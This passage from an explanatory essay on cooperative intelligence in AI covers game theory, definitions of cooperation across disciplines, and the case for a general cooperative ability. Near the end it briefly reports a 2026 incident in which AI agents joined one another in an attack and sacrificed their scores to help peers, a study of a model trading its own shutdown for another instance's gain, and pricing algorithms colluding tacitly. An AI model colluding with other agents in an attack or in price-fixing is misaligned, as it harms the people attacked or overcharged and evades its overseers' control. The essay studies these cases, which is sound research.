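# Cooperative intelligence in AI: can the ability to cooperate be defined and improved as a research target?

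## The question, and the game theory it needs

Cooperative intelligence is the proposed general ability of an agent, human or machine, to achieve joint gains across many situations and with many kinds of partner. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) urged AI researchers to make the ability to cooperate a research target of its own. Legg and Hutter had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) built on this definition in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. For cooperative intelligence, they add a wide range of co-players, meaning the other agents that the agent interacts with, and count only goals that amount to mutual gains.

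Researchers disagree about whether there is a distinct ability to cooperate. How well an agent does with others also depends on its general capability, meaning how well it performs across all kinds of tasks, and on how willing it is to cooperate. Can researchers assess an agent's skill at cooperating separately from both?

In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, the philosopher Skyrms (2007) adapts an example from David Hume that shows how hard it can be to tell why cooperation has failed. Two people sit side by side in a rowing boat, each with one oar, and if only one of them rows, the boat goes in circles. This might happen because one of them cannot row, because both row well but each expected the other to sit still and neither asked, or because one would rather stay on this side of the lake than row. Someone on the shore sees the same circles in every case, and cannot tell whether the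 pair need rowing lessons, a conversation or a better reason to cross.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory gives a way to distinguish between these explanations. A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each possible outcome. In the simplest games, only the order of the numbers matters. A Nash equilibrium (from here on, just an equilibrium) is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. An equilibrium need not be Pareto efficient, and much of the theory of cooperation is about cases where it isn't.

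Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the players' interests agree. In games of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to pass safely, and neither cares whether they keep left or right. Chess is a game of pure conflict, since one player's gain is always the other's loss, so cooperation is impossible. Mixed-motive games fall between these extremes, because the players' interests partly agree and partly clash.

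Pure conflict, as in chess, is uncommon among possible games. If two players each have two actions and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually removes pure conflict, because some pair can then gain by joining forces, if only against the third. A count of abstract games does not show how often each kind occurs in life. Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is rare there too, but they do not try to measure it.

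### The Stag Hunt: willing parties who guess wrong

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. They can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). The first number in each cell is Anna's payoff and the second is Ben's.

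| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Anna hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria. If Ben hunts stag, Anna does best to hunt stag (4 against 3), and if Ben hunts hare, she does best to hunt hare (3 against 0). Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, the only Pareto efficient outcome in the table. Neither would gain by letting the other down, but they can still both end up hunting hare.

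The reason is that each hunter's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Suppose Anna thinks Ben will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag brings her 4*p* on average, and hunting hare brings her 3 whatever Ben does, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above three quarters. If she has no idea what Ben will do and sets *p* at one half, stag brings her only 2 on average, so she should hunt hare. Game theorists call hare the risk-dominant choice in this game because it is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to do either. As Skyrms (2001) puts it in *The Stag Hunt*, rational players can reach the better equilibrium, but "they need a measure of trust to do so".

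People in laboratory experiments do miss it. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 participants who could not talk beforehand and who changed partners between rounds. Three of the eight included a version with payoffs equivalent to those in the table. In that version, about 60% of choices were stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth. By the eighth round, some groups had settled entirely on stag and others entirely on hare. Across all the versions, people chose stag more often when the payoffs made it the better choice even at a fairly high chance that the partner would hunt hare.

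Uncertainty about the other player explains the participants' choices better than a dislike of risk does. Some of the experimenters had used a lottery procedure meant to make participants neutral towards risk, and Dal Bó and colleagues found no consistent difference in how often those participants chose stag. The evidence for uncertainty is indirect, though, because the analysis relates choices to payoffs, and the players' expectations have to be inferred. Experimental design also mattered, with stag more common where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

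A single word can fix this failure. If Anna says "stag" and Ben understands and believes her, his best reply is to hunt stag, so her best choice is to do as she said.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma: full understanding and no cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects sit in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each of them freedom in return for a confession that convicts the other. If both stay silent, both get light sentences, and if both confess, both get heavier ones. To stay silent is to cooperate (with the other suspect) and to confess is to defect. Skyrms gives the game these payoffs, where higher is better:

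| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anna defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defection is better for her either way, and the same holds for him. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

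Better prediction does not help Anna and Ben cooperate. Even if Anna knew exactly what Ben was about to do, she would still defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs. Talk alone does not help either, since a player who promises to stay silent still has the same reason to confess.

Changing the incentives can help. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a conditional commitment. If Anna can bind herself to cooperate if and only if Ben does, Ben in effect chooses between 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, so he cooperates. Repetition can work in a similar way. Skyrms supposes that after every round there is a 60% chance of another, for an average of 2.5 rounds, and he allows only two strategies, "Always defect" and "Trigger". Trigger cooperates until the other player defects and then defects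 for good. Two Trigger players each earn 3 a round, or 7.5 in all on average, and two constant defectors each earn 2 a round, or 5. A defector who meets a Trigger player earns 4 in the first round and then 2 a round for an average of 1.5 more rounds, for a total of 7. The Trigger player earns 1 in the first round and 3 over the rest, for a total of 4.

| | Ben plays Trigger | Ben always defects |
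|---|---|---|
| **Anna plays Trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 7 |
| **Anna always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a Stag Hunt, because Trigger is now the best reply to Trigger and constant defection is the best reply to itself. Incentives no longer rule out cooperation, but each player now has to predict what the other will do. With these numbers, Anna should play Trigger only if she thinks Ben is more than two-thirds likely to play it too. So whether the obstacle to cooperation is incentives or prediction can depend on how long the players expect to deal with each other, and an observer who sees a single round may misjudge which game they are playing.

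The dilemma also shows a limit of Pareto efficiency as a measure of success. Mutual cooperation is efficient, but so are the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, because any other outcome would be worse for the exploiter. Ranking these outcomes requires a welfare function, a rule that combines all parties' payoffs into one score.

### Opportunity, capability and disposition

A cooperative opportunity is a situation in which agents could all do better, or avoid a shared loss, by acting jointly. Both games contain one, but chess does not. An opportunity may require very little of the players. Skyrms describes two people in a boat, each with a full set of oars, with a hot dinner waiting on the far shore. Each prefers to row whatever the other does, because rowing gets them home sooner. Their success is therefore very little evidence of skill at cooperating.

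A cooperative capability is an ability that helps an agent reach joint gains. In the Stag Hunt, an agent benefits from being able to predict its partner or make itself understood. The useful capability in the Prisoner's Dilemma is commitment, the ability to bind oneself to a future action so that others can rely on it. Dafoe and colleagues also include the ability to build institutions, such as norms and laws, which belong more to a group than to any one member.

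A cooperative disposition is an agent's tendency to cooperate when it could. Read the numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma as money, and suppose that Anna values each unit of Ben's money at some fraction *w* of her own. If Ben cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and defecting 4 + *w*. If he defects, the values are 1 + 4*w* and 2 + 2*w*. In both cases, cooperating is worth more once *w* is above one half. Anna then cooperates because she cares more about Ben, without having learned any new skill, and in terms of what she now values, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues take the agents' fundamental preferences as given and ask what agents with those preferences could achieve together.

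A stronger disposition to cooperate is not always better. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, warns in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* against mistaking pure altruism for cooperativeness, because an agent that cooperates in every Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to exploit and few people would want to deploy it. In the statistical model that Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) present in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, the chance of success at a task only rises with the relevant capability. For a disposition, which they call a "propensity", the chance of success is highest within a band and falls when the propensity is below or above it. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, but very cautious and very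 reckless choosers will both miss it.

Cooperation does not fit this scheme perfectly. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that both players know will last exactly ten rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because there are no later rounds to influence. That removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. Players who follow this reasoning all the way, and know that the other does too, defect from the start. Players who cannot follow it that far may cooperate for a while and earn more. A skill that helps in one cooperative situation can therefore do harm in another, which makes it harder to treat such skills as parts of a single ability.

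### AI agents as players

Most of the AI systems discussed here are reinforcement learners or language-model agents. A reinforcement learner tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time, without needing to be shown the right move. In the simulations in *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), for example, two learning agents played the Stag Hunt repeatedly without knowing the payoff table, and they settled on the better equilibrium when they learned slowly and made mistakes. A language-model agent combines a model trained to produce text with code, called scaffolding, that can keep a memory for the model, do its arithmetic and enforce rules on what it does.

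Such agents now interact in real work, and their failures resemble those in the two games. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a failure to cooperate miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. There are also signs that general capability does not ensure cooperation. In *CooperBench* (2026), coding agents working together did much worse than one agent with the same total workload, and in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), the more capable models sometimes helped less, even though they lost nothing by helping.

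The cause of a result is often hard to establish. An agent too weak at strategy to see how it could profit from defecting will look cooperative, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns against finding this reassuring. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, therefore propose experiments in which rival explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose an agent helps a copy of itself, and the experimenter then makes the copy's reward conflict with the agent's. The agent should keep helping if it values the copy's success for its own sake, and stop if it helped only because the two had the same goal. This inference assumes that the experimenter has changed nothing else, so Perrault and Wilder recommend several designs with different assumptions.

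### The views and what divides them

Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperative intelligence can be general in scope, is separate from an agent's goals, and deserves its own research. A sceptic may reply that capable AI systems will cooperate well without special effort, since prediction and planning are useful everywhere. Others see cooperative intelligence as only a collection of separate capabilities, some of them dangerous, and would advance them selectively. The Cooperative AI Foundation leans towards this view in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, where it asks for definitions that separate desirable from undesirable uses. In two other views, intelligence comes from cooperation. One is that general intelligence evolved out of social life, and the other is that training AI systems together could produce it again.

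The disagreement is partly about how to measure cooperation: which outcomes should count as success, and whether any test can separate skill from willingness. It is also about whether social ability is distinct from general intelligence, in people and in machines, and whether cooperation improves as AI systems become more capable. Some researchers hope it would be enough to align each system, so that it tries to do what the people it works for want. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives reason to doubt this, because two faithful agents can serve two people whose interests conflict. Differential progress, the strategy of speeding up helpful skills ahead of harmful ones, is difficult here because an agent able to make a credible promise can usually make a credible threat.

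## What biologists, economists and AI researchers mean by cooperation

Biologists, economists and AI researchers define cooperation differently. Some definitions depend on why a behaviour exists, some on which move an agent chose, and some only on the outcome for everyone involved. Anyone measuring cooperation in AI systems has to choose a definition, because the same behaviour by two programs can count as cooperation under one and not under another.

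### Biology: help that natural selection has favoured

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton began to sort social behaviours by their effects on two individuals, the one who acts and the one on the receiving end. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, proposed the term "mutual benefit" for the one combination that lacked an agreed name, which gives this table:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
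|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

In Hamilton's classification, gains and losses are measured in offspring over the actor's whole life, so an animal that shares food today and gets food back next week has lost nothing. Biologists often call this "reciprocal altruism", but under Hamilton's classification it is mutual benefit.

For West and colleagues, a behaviour is cooperation if it benefits another individual and natural selection has favoured it at least partly because of that benefit. An elephant that produces dung helps the beetles that feed on it, but this is not cooperation, because elephants would produce dung even if there were no beetles. Two species of bacteria that live on each other's waste are not cooperating either, although both gain. They would be cooperating if one species had evolved to produce extra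 waste because this made the other grow and give more in return. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, apply the same test to bacteria, but not all biologists do. Virologists often use the word for traits that help others only as a by-product, according to *The evolution of cheating in viruses*.

Of the behaviours in the table, altruism is the hardest to explain, since a behaviour that leaves an animal with fewer offspring should die out. Hamilton explained it by the genes that relatives share. Under his rule, selection favours help when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability that the two share a given gene by descent, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more.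 Then *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than the one offspring given up, so a gene for this behaviour spreads. If the recipient is a first cousin, *rb* is only 0.375 and the gene declines.

Biologists' definition of cooperation doesn't depend on what the animal wants or knows. West and colleagues separate how a behaviour works from why it evolved, using the example of black-headed gulls, which clear broken eggshells out of their nests. The gulls do this because they tend to remove light, pale objects with frilly edges, but the habit evolved because it makes the brood harder for predators to find.

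*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) uses a narrower definition, in which a cooperator bears a cost *c* so that someone else receives a benefit *b*. A defector does neither. Two cooperators each get *b* − *c*, and two defectors each get 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −*c* and the defector gets *b*. Whenever *b* is larger than *c*, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. (Anna and Ben's game has *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, with 2 added to every payoff.) The Stag Hunt does not fit this definition because hunting stag has no fixed cost. If Anna switches from hare to stag, she gains 1 when Ben hunts stag and loses 3 when he hunts hare.

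The narrower definition leaves out help that leaves the helper better off. West and colleagues describe pairs in which an individual who invests *x* produces 3*x*, which the two share equally. If only one invests, it gets back 1.5*x*, a net gain of 0.5*x*. Its partner gains 1.5*x* without investing, and some theorists have called the investor altruistic because the partner gains more. West and colleagues object that selection depends on how an individual does within the whole population, and by that measure the investor has gained.

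### Economics: a move, a bargain and a contract

When economists run a Prisoner's Dilemma in the laboratory, "cooperation" is the name of a move. They can count how often people choose it without knowing why. This works well as long as everyone agrees which move counts as cooperative, but in richer settings somebody has to decide. For a 2024 contest between language-model agents, with scenarios that included haggling and collective action by workers, Smith and colleagues sorted the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones beforehand. They then scored an agent by the share of players in its scenario who played jointly cooperative strategies. They therefore did not have to compare one agent's welfare with another's, but any mistake in the labels carries over into the scores.

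Economists also use "cooperation" to describe reaching a bargain that leaves both parties better off. Suppose a seller values a boat at 60 and a buyer values it at 100. Any price in between benefits both, and if they fail to agree, they lose a possible combined gain of 40. A price of 80 gives each of them 20. A price of 95 gives the seller 35 and the buyer 5, which is still a mutually beneficial bargain, even if the seller is unfriendly. To measure how much of the possible gain a pair achieved, a researcher has to know both valuations, and each party has a reason to misstate its own.

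Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements, so it does not study whether they will cooperate or keep their word. It usually studies which groups will form and how they should divide what they earn. Suppose Anna owns a fishing boat and needs at least one person to crew it. She can earn 6 with either Ben or Cara and 9 with both, while anyone working alone earns nothing, as do Ben and Cara without her. The Shapley value, a well-known rule for dividing the earnings, pays each player the average of what they add over all the orders in which the three could join. Of the six possible orders, Anna adds 0 in the two where she joins first, 6 in the two where she joins second and 9 in the two where she joins last, so she gets 5. Ben and Cara get 2 each. The calculation requires the earnings of every possible group.

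Non-cooperative game theory assumes no outside enforcement, so players keep a promise only if doing so is in their interest when the time comes. Most research on how cooperation arises uses this theory, including the work on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. An enforceable contract to stay silent would end the two suspects' dilemma, as would a conditional commitment. Which theory describes AI agents better, cooperative or non-cooperative, therefore depends on whether they can bind themselves in this way, for example through code that each can inspect.

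### AI: one reward or several

Much AI research on cooperation studies teams whose members all receive the same reward. The card game Hanabi, in which the players win or lose together, is a common test. Team members in these settings have no conflicting interests, so they only have to work out who should do what. *CooperBench* uses "cooperation" in much the same way, for coding agents that divide one workload between them. The measure of cooperation is how well the team performs.

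Dafoe and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers agents with separate interests. They describe problems of cooperation as those where agents could improve their joint welfare "but are not easily able to do so". In a footnote, they suggest thinking of cooperation itself as a set of actions that benefits all the players when they could have ended up with an outcome worse for everyone. By this definition, one player's move cannot be cooperation on its own. If Anna stays silent and Ben confesses, the two have not cooperated, even though Anna made the cooperative move. The players also don't have to think about each other. Dafoe and colleagues list understanding among the capabilities that cooperation needs, but they count behaviour that evolution or trial and error has fitted to other players without deliberate reasoning.

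Giving agents a shared reward turns a problem with separate interests into a team problem. If Anna and Ben each receive the sum of their two payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both do better by cooperating, as Anna did once she cared enough about Ben's money. A developer who trains both agents can make this change in one line of code, but two companies whose agents negotiate with each other usually can't, because neither would agree to work for the other's profit. Good results from teams with a shared reward are therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would behave in a negotiation.

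### Philosophy: shared intention

Many philosophers think cooperation also depends on what the participants have in mind. Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust their steps to avoid each other, but they are not walking together. Bratman (1992), in *Shared Cooperative Activity*, requires that participants respond to each other's intentions and actions, that each intends the joint activity, and that each is committed to helping the others do their part. His later account, set out in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, also requires that the intentions depend on each other and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone involved knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Blomberg, in *Intentional cooperation*, takes it as a minimum that the participants cannot physically force each other to carry out the plan in a certain way. Tuomela (2011), in *Cooperation as Joint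 Action*, distinguishes people who act together for individual goals, even shared ones, from people who act as a group, or "we", and argues that social science needs both notions.

### Four cases

A cleaner fish eats parasites off a larger fish, its client. It could also bite the client's healthy flesh, but clients that get bitten tend to chase it or go elsewhere, so it mostly holds back.

When two firms secretly agree to keep their prices high, each could make a quick profit by undercutting the other. If neither does, both earn more than they would by competing, and their customers pay more.

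A buyer values a boat at 100, and its owner values it at 60. The buyer threatens to sink the boat that night unless the owner sells it for 10, so the owner sells.

Two programs run on one server, and neither has any information about the other. Every night, the first compresses its old files to reduce its storage bill, which happens to free disk space that the second needs. The second closes idle connections to speed itself up, which also speeds up the first.

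| What counts as cooperation | Cleaner fish and client | Price-fixing firms | Forced sale | Accidental help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help that selection favoured for its benefit to another | Yes, for not biting | Only by analogy | No, selfishness | No |
| Help at a cost to the helper | Yes, for not biting | Yes, towards each other | Only if measured from before the threat | No |
| The cooperative move in a dilemma | Yes | Yes | No | No |
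| A mutually beneficial bargain | No, they negotiate nothing | Yes, for the firms | Only if measured from the threat | No |
| A binding agreement | No | No, courts will not enforce it | No, for the same reason | No |
| A team with one reward | No | No | No | No |
| A joint gain | Yes | Yes, for the firms | Only if measured from the threat | Yes |
| A shared intention | Almost certainly not | Yes, if they planned it together | No | No |

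A cleaner fish does two things at once that biologists would classify differently. Eating parasites might just be feeding that happens to benefit the client, like the beetles' dung. But the cleaner gives up food when it holds back from biting the client, and West and colleagues cite cleaner fish among the cases where punishment has been shown or argued to keep cooperation stable.

Price-fixing is cooperation by most of these definitions if customers' losses are ignored, so anyone applying one of them has to decide first whose gains matter. Firms can also end up fixing prices without a shared intention. Dafoe and colleagues cite work in economics and law arguing that pricing algorithms could make collusion more likely even if the firms never communicate. Two such algorithms might settle on high prices without any plan to do so, and the firms would gain just as they would from a secret agreement.

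Whether the forced sale counts as cooperation depends on the starting point. Both parties gain compared with a sunk boat, the owner by 10 and the buyer by 90, but the owner loses 50 compared with the evening before the threat. Adding up their payoffs does not settle the question, because the boat moves from someone who values it at 60 to someone who values it at 100, and the total rises by 40 just as it would in a free sale at 80. Dafoe and colleagues clearly do not want to count the forced sale as cooperation, since they contrast cooperation with coercion, but their footnote does not specify the starting point. Anyone who uses their definition to score AI agents has to fix it in advance, or successful extortion may score as highly as a free sale.

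The two programs count as cooperating only if cooperation requires nothing more than a joint gain. They had no difficulty to overcome, like the two rowers who each had a full set of oars, so by Dafoe and colleagues' account they did not face a problem of cooperation.

### What researchers would need to know about an AI system

A log of what happened is enough to count moves or record a team's score. To measure joint gains, bargains or what an agent gives up by helping, a researcher also needs to know the payoffs, which are often uncertain for AI systems. When an agent buys or drives on someone's behalf, the person's gains can stand in for the agent's. Perrault and Wilder point out that when an agent acts for nobody in particular, it is unclear what counts as a gain for it, and experimenters cannot pay it as they would a human volunteer. In place of money, they used fictional credits and types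 of task that the models would give up some credits to do.

The biological definition requires a history of selection. Training is a rough counterpart. A developer can in principle repeat it without rewarding the benefit to the partner and see whether the helpful behaviour still appears, whereas biologists can seldom rerun evolution. But a language model may help others because it learned from human text in which people do, and a rule that a programmer wrote by hand has no history of selection. West and colleagues consider the forces that maintain a trait as well as those that first produced it, and it is hard to say what would maintain a behaviour once training has ended and the model no longer changes.

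Shared intention depends on what the agents have in mind, and so does altruism, which psychologists define by motive. This made it difficult for Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, to test whether AI models show concern for one another. In one test, an agent had filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs, and a second agent could do nothing unless the first gave up some of its places. Grok 4.3 was the most willing of five models to do so. Cassel and colleagues call this only "apparent" concern, because an agent might share to serve some larger goal of its own.

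Reading a model's stated reasoning only partly helps to explain its behaviour. Perrault and Wilder changed the conditions of their experiment and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned the matching motive, such as reputation when others would see the decision. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could read, most of the change in behaviour came in responses that mentioned the motive. For GPT Sol 5.6, they had only summaries, and several clear changes in behaviour hardly showed up in them.

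Most of these definitions also assume two separate parties, an assumption that may not hold for AI systems. Perrault and Wilder gave GPT Sol 5.6 the option of having its own instance shut down and another instance receive 10,000 extra credits. It usually accepted when the prompt called the other instance its "continuation" and almost never when the prompt called it a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. When it accepted, it may have been helping another agent or providing for what it treated as its own future. The same doubt applies to the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents joined one another in an attack and some sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the rest. The evaluation group METR attributed their joining to "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues think that the agents may instead have treated the whole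 swarm as themselves, in which case their sacrifices were not altruistic.

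## The view that cooperative intelligence is one ability, separate from an agent's goals

The case for a general ability to cooperate starts from the observation that very different problems have much in common. Dafoe and colleagues give road traffic and pandemics as examples. A driver who wants to cross several busy lanes needs another driver to leave a gap, and that driver will do so only if they expect the first to keep crossing instead of staying in front of them. A government willing to share medical supplies needs to know that its neighbours will not withhold theirs in a crisis. In both cases, one party would help if it could rely on what the other will do next. An agent that learned to solve this problem of trust in one setting might therefore be able to solve it in others.

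There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Dafoe and colleagues cite an argument from political science that rational agents fail to cooperate only because they lack information or cannot commit themselves. This holds even when they want something that can't be divided. Two heirs who want the same house could toss a coin for it if both could bind themselves to accept the result, so the obstacle is commitment. If there are only two basic obstacles, a fairly small set of skills could solve many cooperation problems. The argument covers only rational agents, though, and people and AI systems also fail to cooperate for other reasons.

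The main evidence that the ability can be general comes from human history. Dafoe and colleagues believe that humans began with a narrow cooperative intelligence, which solved a limited class of problems and failed when circumstances changed, and that it later became general enough to deal with personal disputes, cross-border pollution and arms control. This is better evidence about societies than about individuals, because most of the progress may have come from better laws, markets and treaties rather than from people becoming more skilful at cooperating.

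Many of AI's most famous successes came in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. These games are convenient because, with two players, a strategy that guards against the worst the opponent can do is also an equilibrium strategy, and there are efficient methods for computing it. But agents can't learn to cooperate by playing them, and they are a small minority of possible games.

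To measure this focus, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers on multi-agent situations by keyword and counted citations to them. Papers on pure conflict received about 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. The researchers call their sorting rough.

Dafoe and others presented the proposal to a wider scientific audience in a 2021 comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, developers typically build autonomous AI systems in non-social environments, and the comment recommends instead building systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action. This criticism is different from the one about chess, because a chess program must at least take an opponent into account, while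 an agent trained alone has no one else to consider.

### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

According to Dafoe and colleagues, cooperation requires four capabilities. The first, understanding, means taking proper account of the consequences of one's actions and of what others want, believe and will do. They illustrate it with two researchers choosing a problem to work on. Ben prefers problem X whatever Anna does, while Anna mainly wants to work on the same problem as Ben. As before, Anna's payoff is listed first.

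| | Ben works on X | Ben works on Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna works on X** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Anna works on Y** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

If Anna knows what Ben wants, she can predict that he will choose X, so she joins him and both get 1. If she thinks he is equally likely to choose either, she expects 0.45 from X and 0.5 from Y, so she picks Y. Ben then works on X alone, and both do worse. Unlike the Stag Hunt, this game has only one equilibrium, so Anna only needs to know Ben's preferences.

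It often takes more understanding to start cooperating than to continue. Through long practice, a sports team can learn to move almost as one without a theory of why their coordination works. Two parties who have never cooperated lack that experience, so they have to imagine the benefits or discover them by chance.

Two hunters in a Stag Hunt can coordinate with one word if both know what it means. Dafoe and colleagues call this shared background "common ground". The amount needed depends on the task. Scuba divers manage with a few signs that each have one exact meaning, but those signs would not be enough to negotiate a contract. Speed also matters. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Moscow and Washington set up a hotline afterwards.

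Talk may fail when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve.

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Anna drives straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Anna can announce that she will drive straight, but Ben can pretend not to hear or not to believe her, and they may still crash. Anna could prevent this by committing to drive straight, for example by locking her steering. If Ben sees that she can no longer steer, his best reply is to swerve, which gives him 0.5 instead of 0. Anna then gets three times as much as he does. But if both lock their steering at the same moment, neither can avoid the crash.

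Conditional commitments are harder to make but can achieve more. Dafoe and colleagues cite as an example an agreement among US states to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. Each state's promise takes effect only if enough other states make the same one, so no state has to go first and hope the rest follow.

The last of the four, institutions, covers conventions, norms and formal rules. On a file-sharing network, everyone wants to download, but nobody gains directly from uploading. Users may at first refuse to share with people who share nothing. Later, the designers can build this rule into the network by slowing downloads for those who do not contribute. Even selfish users then benefit from uploading, although they are no better at predicting, talking or promising than before.

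An institution is therefore not an ability of an agent in the way the other three are. Dafoe and colleagues recognise this difference when they contrast an individual, who wants to do well with others, with a planner, who looks for rules that would benefit a whole population. An individual can still be good at learning norms, following them or suggesting better ones, and they think the most competent individuals would have to reason like planners. But they also define social intelligence as an ability of groups, so a group of mediocre partners with excellent rules could have a lot of it.

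The list also leaves open whether cooperative intelligence is one ability or several. Someone could judge people well but negotiate badly. On the strongest version of the view, the skills belong together because they serve one purpose and make up for each other's gaps. For example, a promise can make it unnecessary to guess what someone will do. This does not imply that an agent with one of the skills will tend to have the rest, which would need evidence from tests.

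### Better at cooperating, but no kinder

Dafoe and colleagues hold preferences fixed, so by their standard Anna did not become better at cooperating when she came to care about Ben's money. She would have become better if she had found a way to make a binding conditional promise while caring only about her own money.

The same goes for bargaining. In the boat sale, any price between 60 and 100 benefits both parties, but each may misstate what the boat is worth to them to get a better price, and they may give up without a deal. Suppose each tells a mediator their true valuation in confidence, and the mediator tells them only that a deal is possible. They now have a reason to keep talking, although each still wants the best price they can get.

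This separation suits agents that act for other people. Someone who sends an AI agent to buy a boat wants it to recognise a good deal and close it, not to pay 95 out of sympathy for the seller. Getting the agent to want what its user wants is a problem for alignment research, which Dafoe and colleagues place largely outside their field. They also warn that many cooperative skills are useful for coercion.

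### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

The formal version of the view builds on a measure of intelligence in general. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe an agent that, like a reinforcement learner, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards from it. The rewards in any one environment can never add up to more than 1. The environment sets the goal by deciding what to reward, so the measure concerns how well an agent pursues the goals it is given. Their formula is:

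Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward stays within the limit. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

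Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and so weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the most complex environment and none in the others scores 0.125. A learner that earns 0.4 in all three scores 0.35. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learning program. They note that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

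The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards this kind of judgement on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the definition is hard to turn into a usable test because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly for every case.

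The sum covers every computable environment, including those with partners, rivals and crowds. But Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, explain that environments generated at random from the formal definition would almost never contain social behaviour. Describing an interesting partner takes a long program, so environments with such partners have very little weight. An agent could therefore score well on the measure and still be very bad at dealing with others, so a separate measure of cooperation may still be needed.

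### Adding a range of partners

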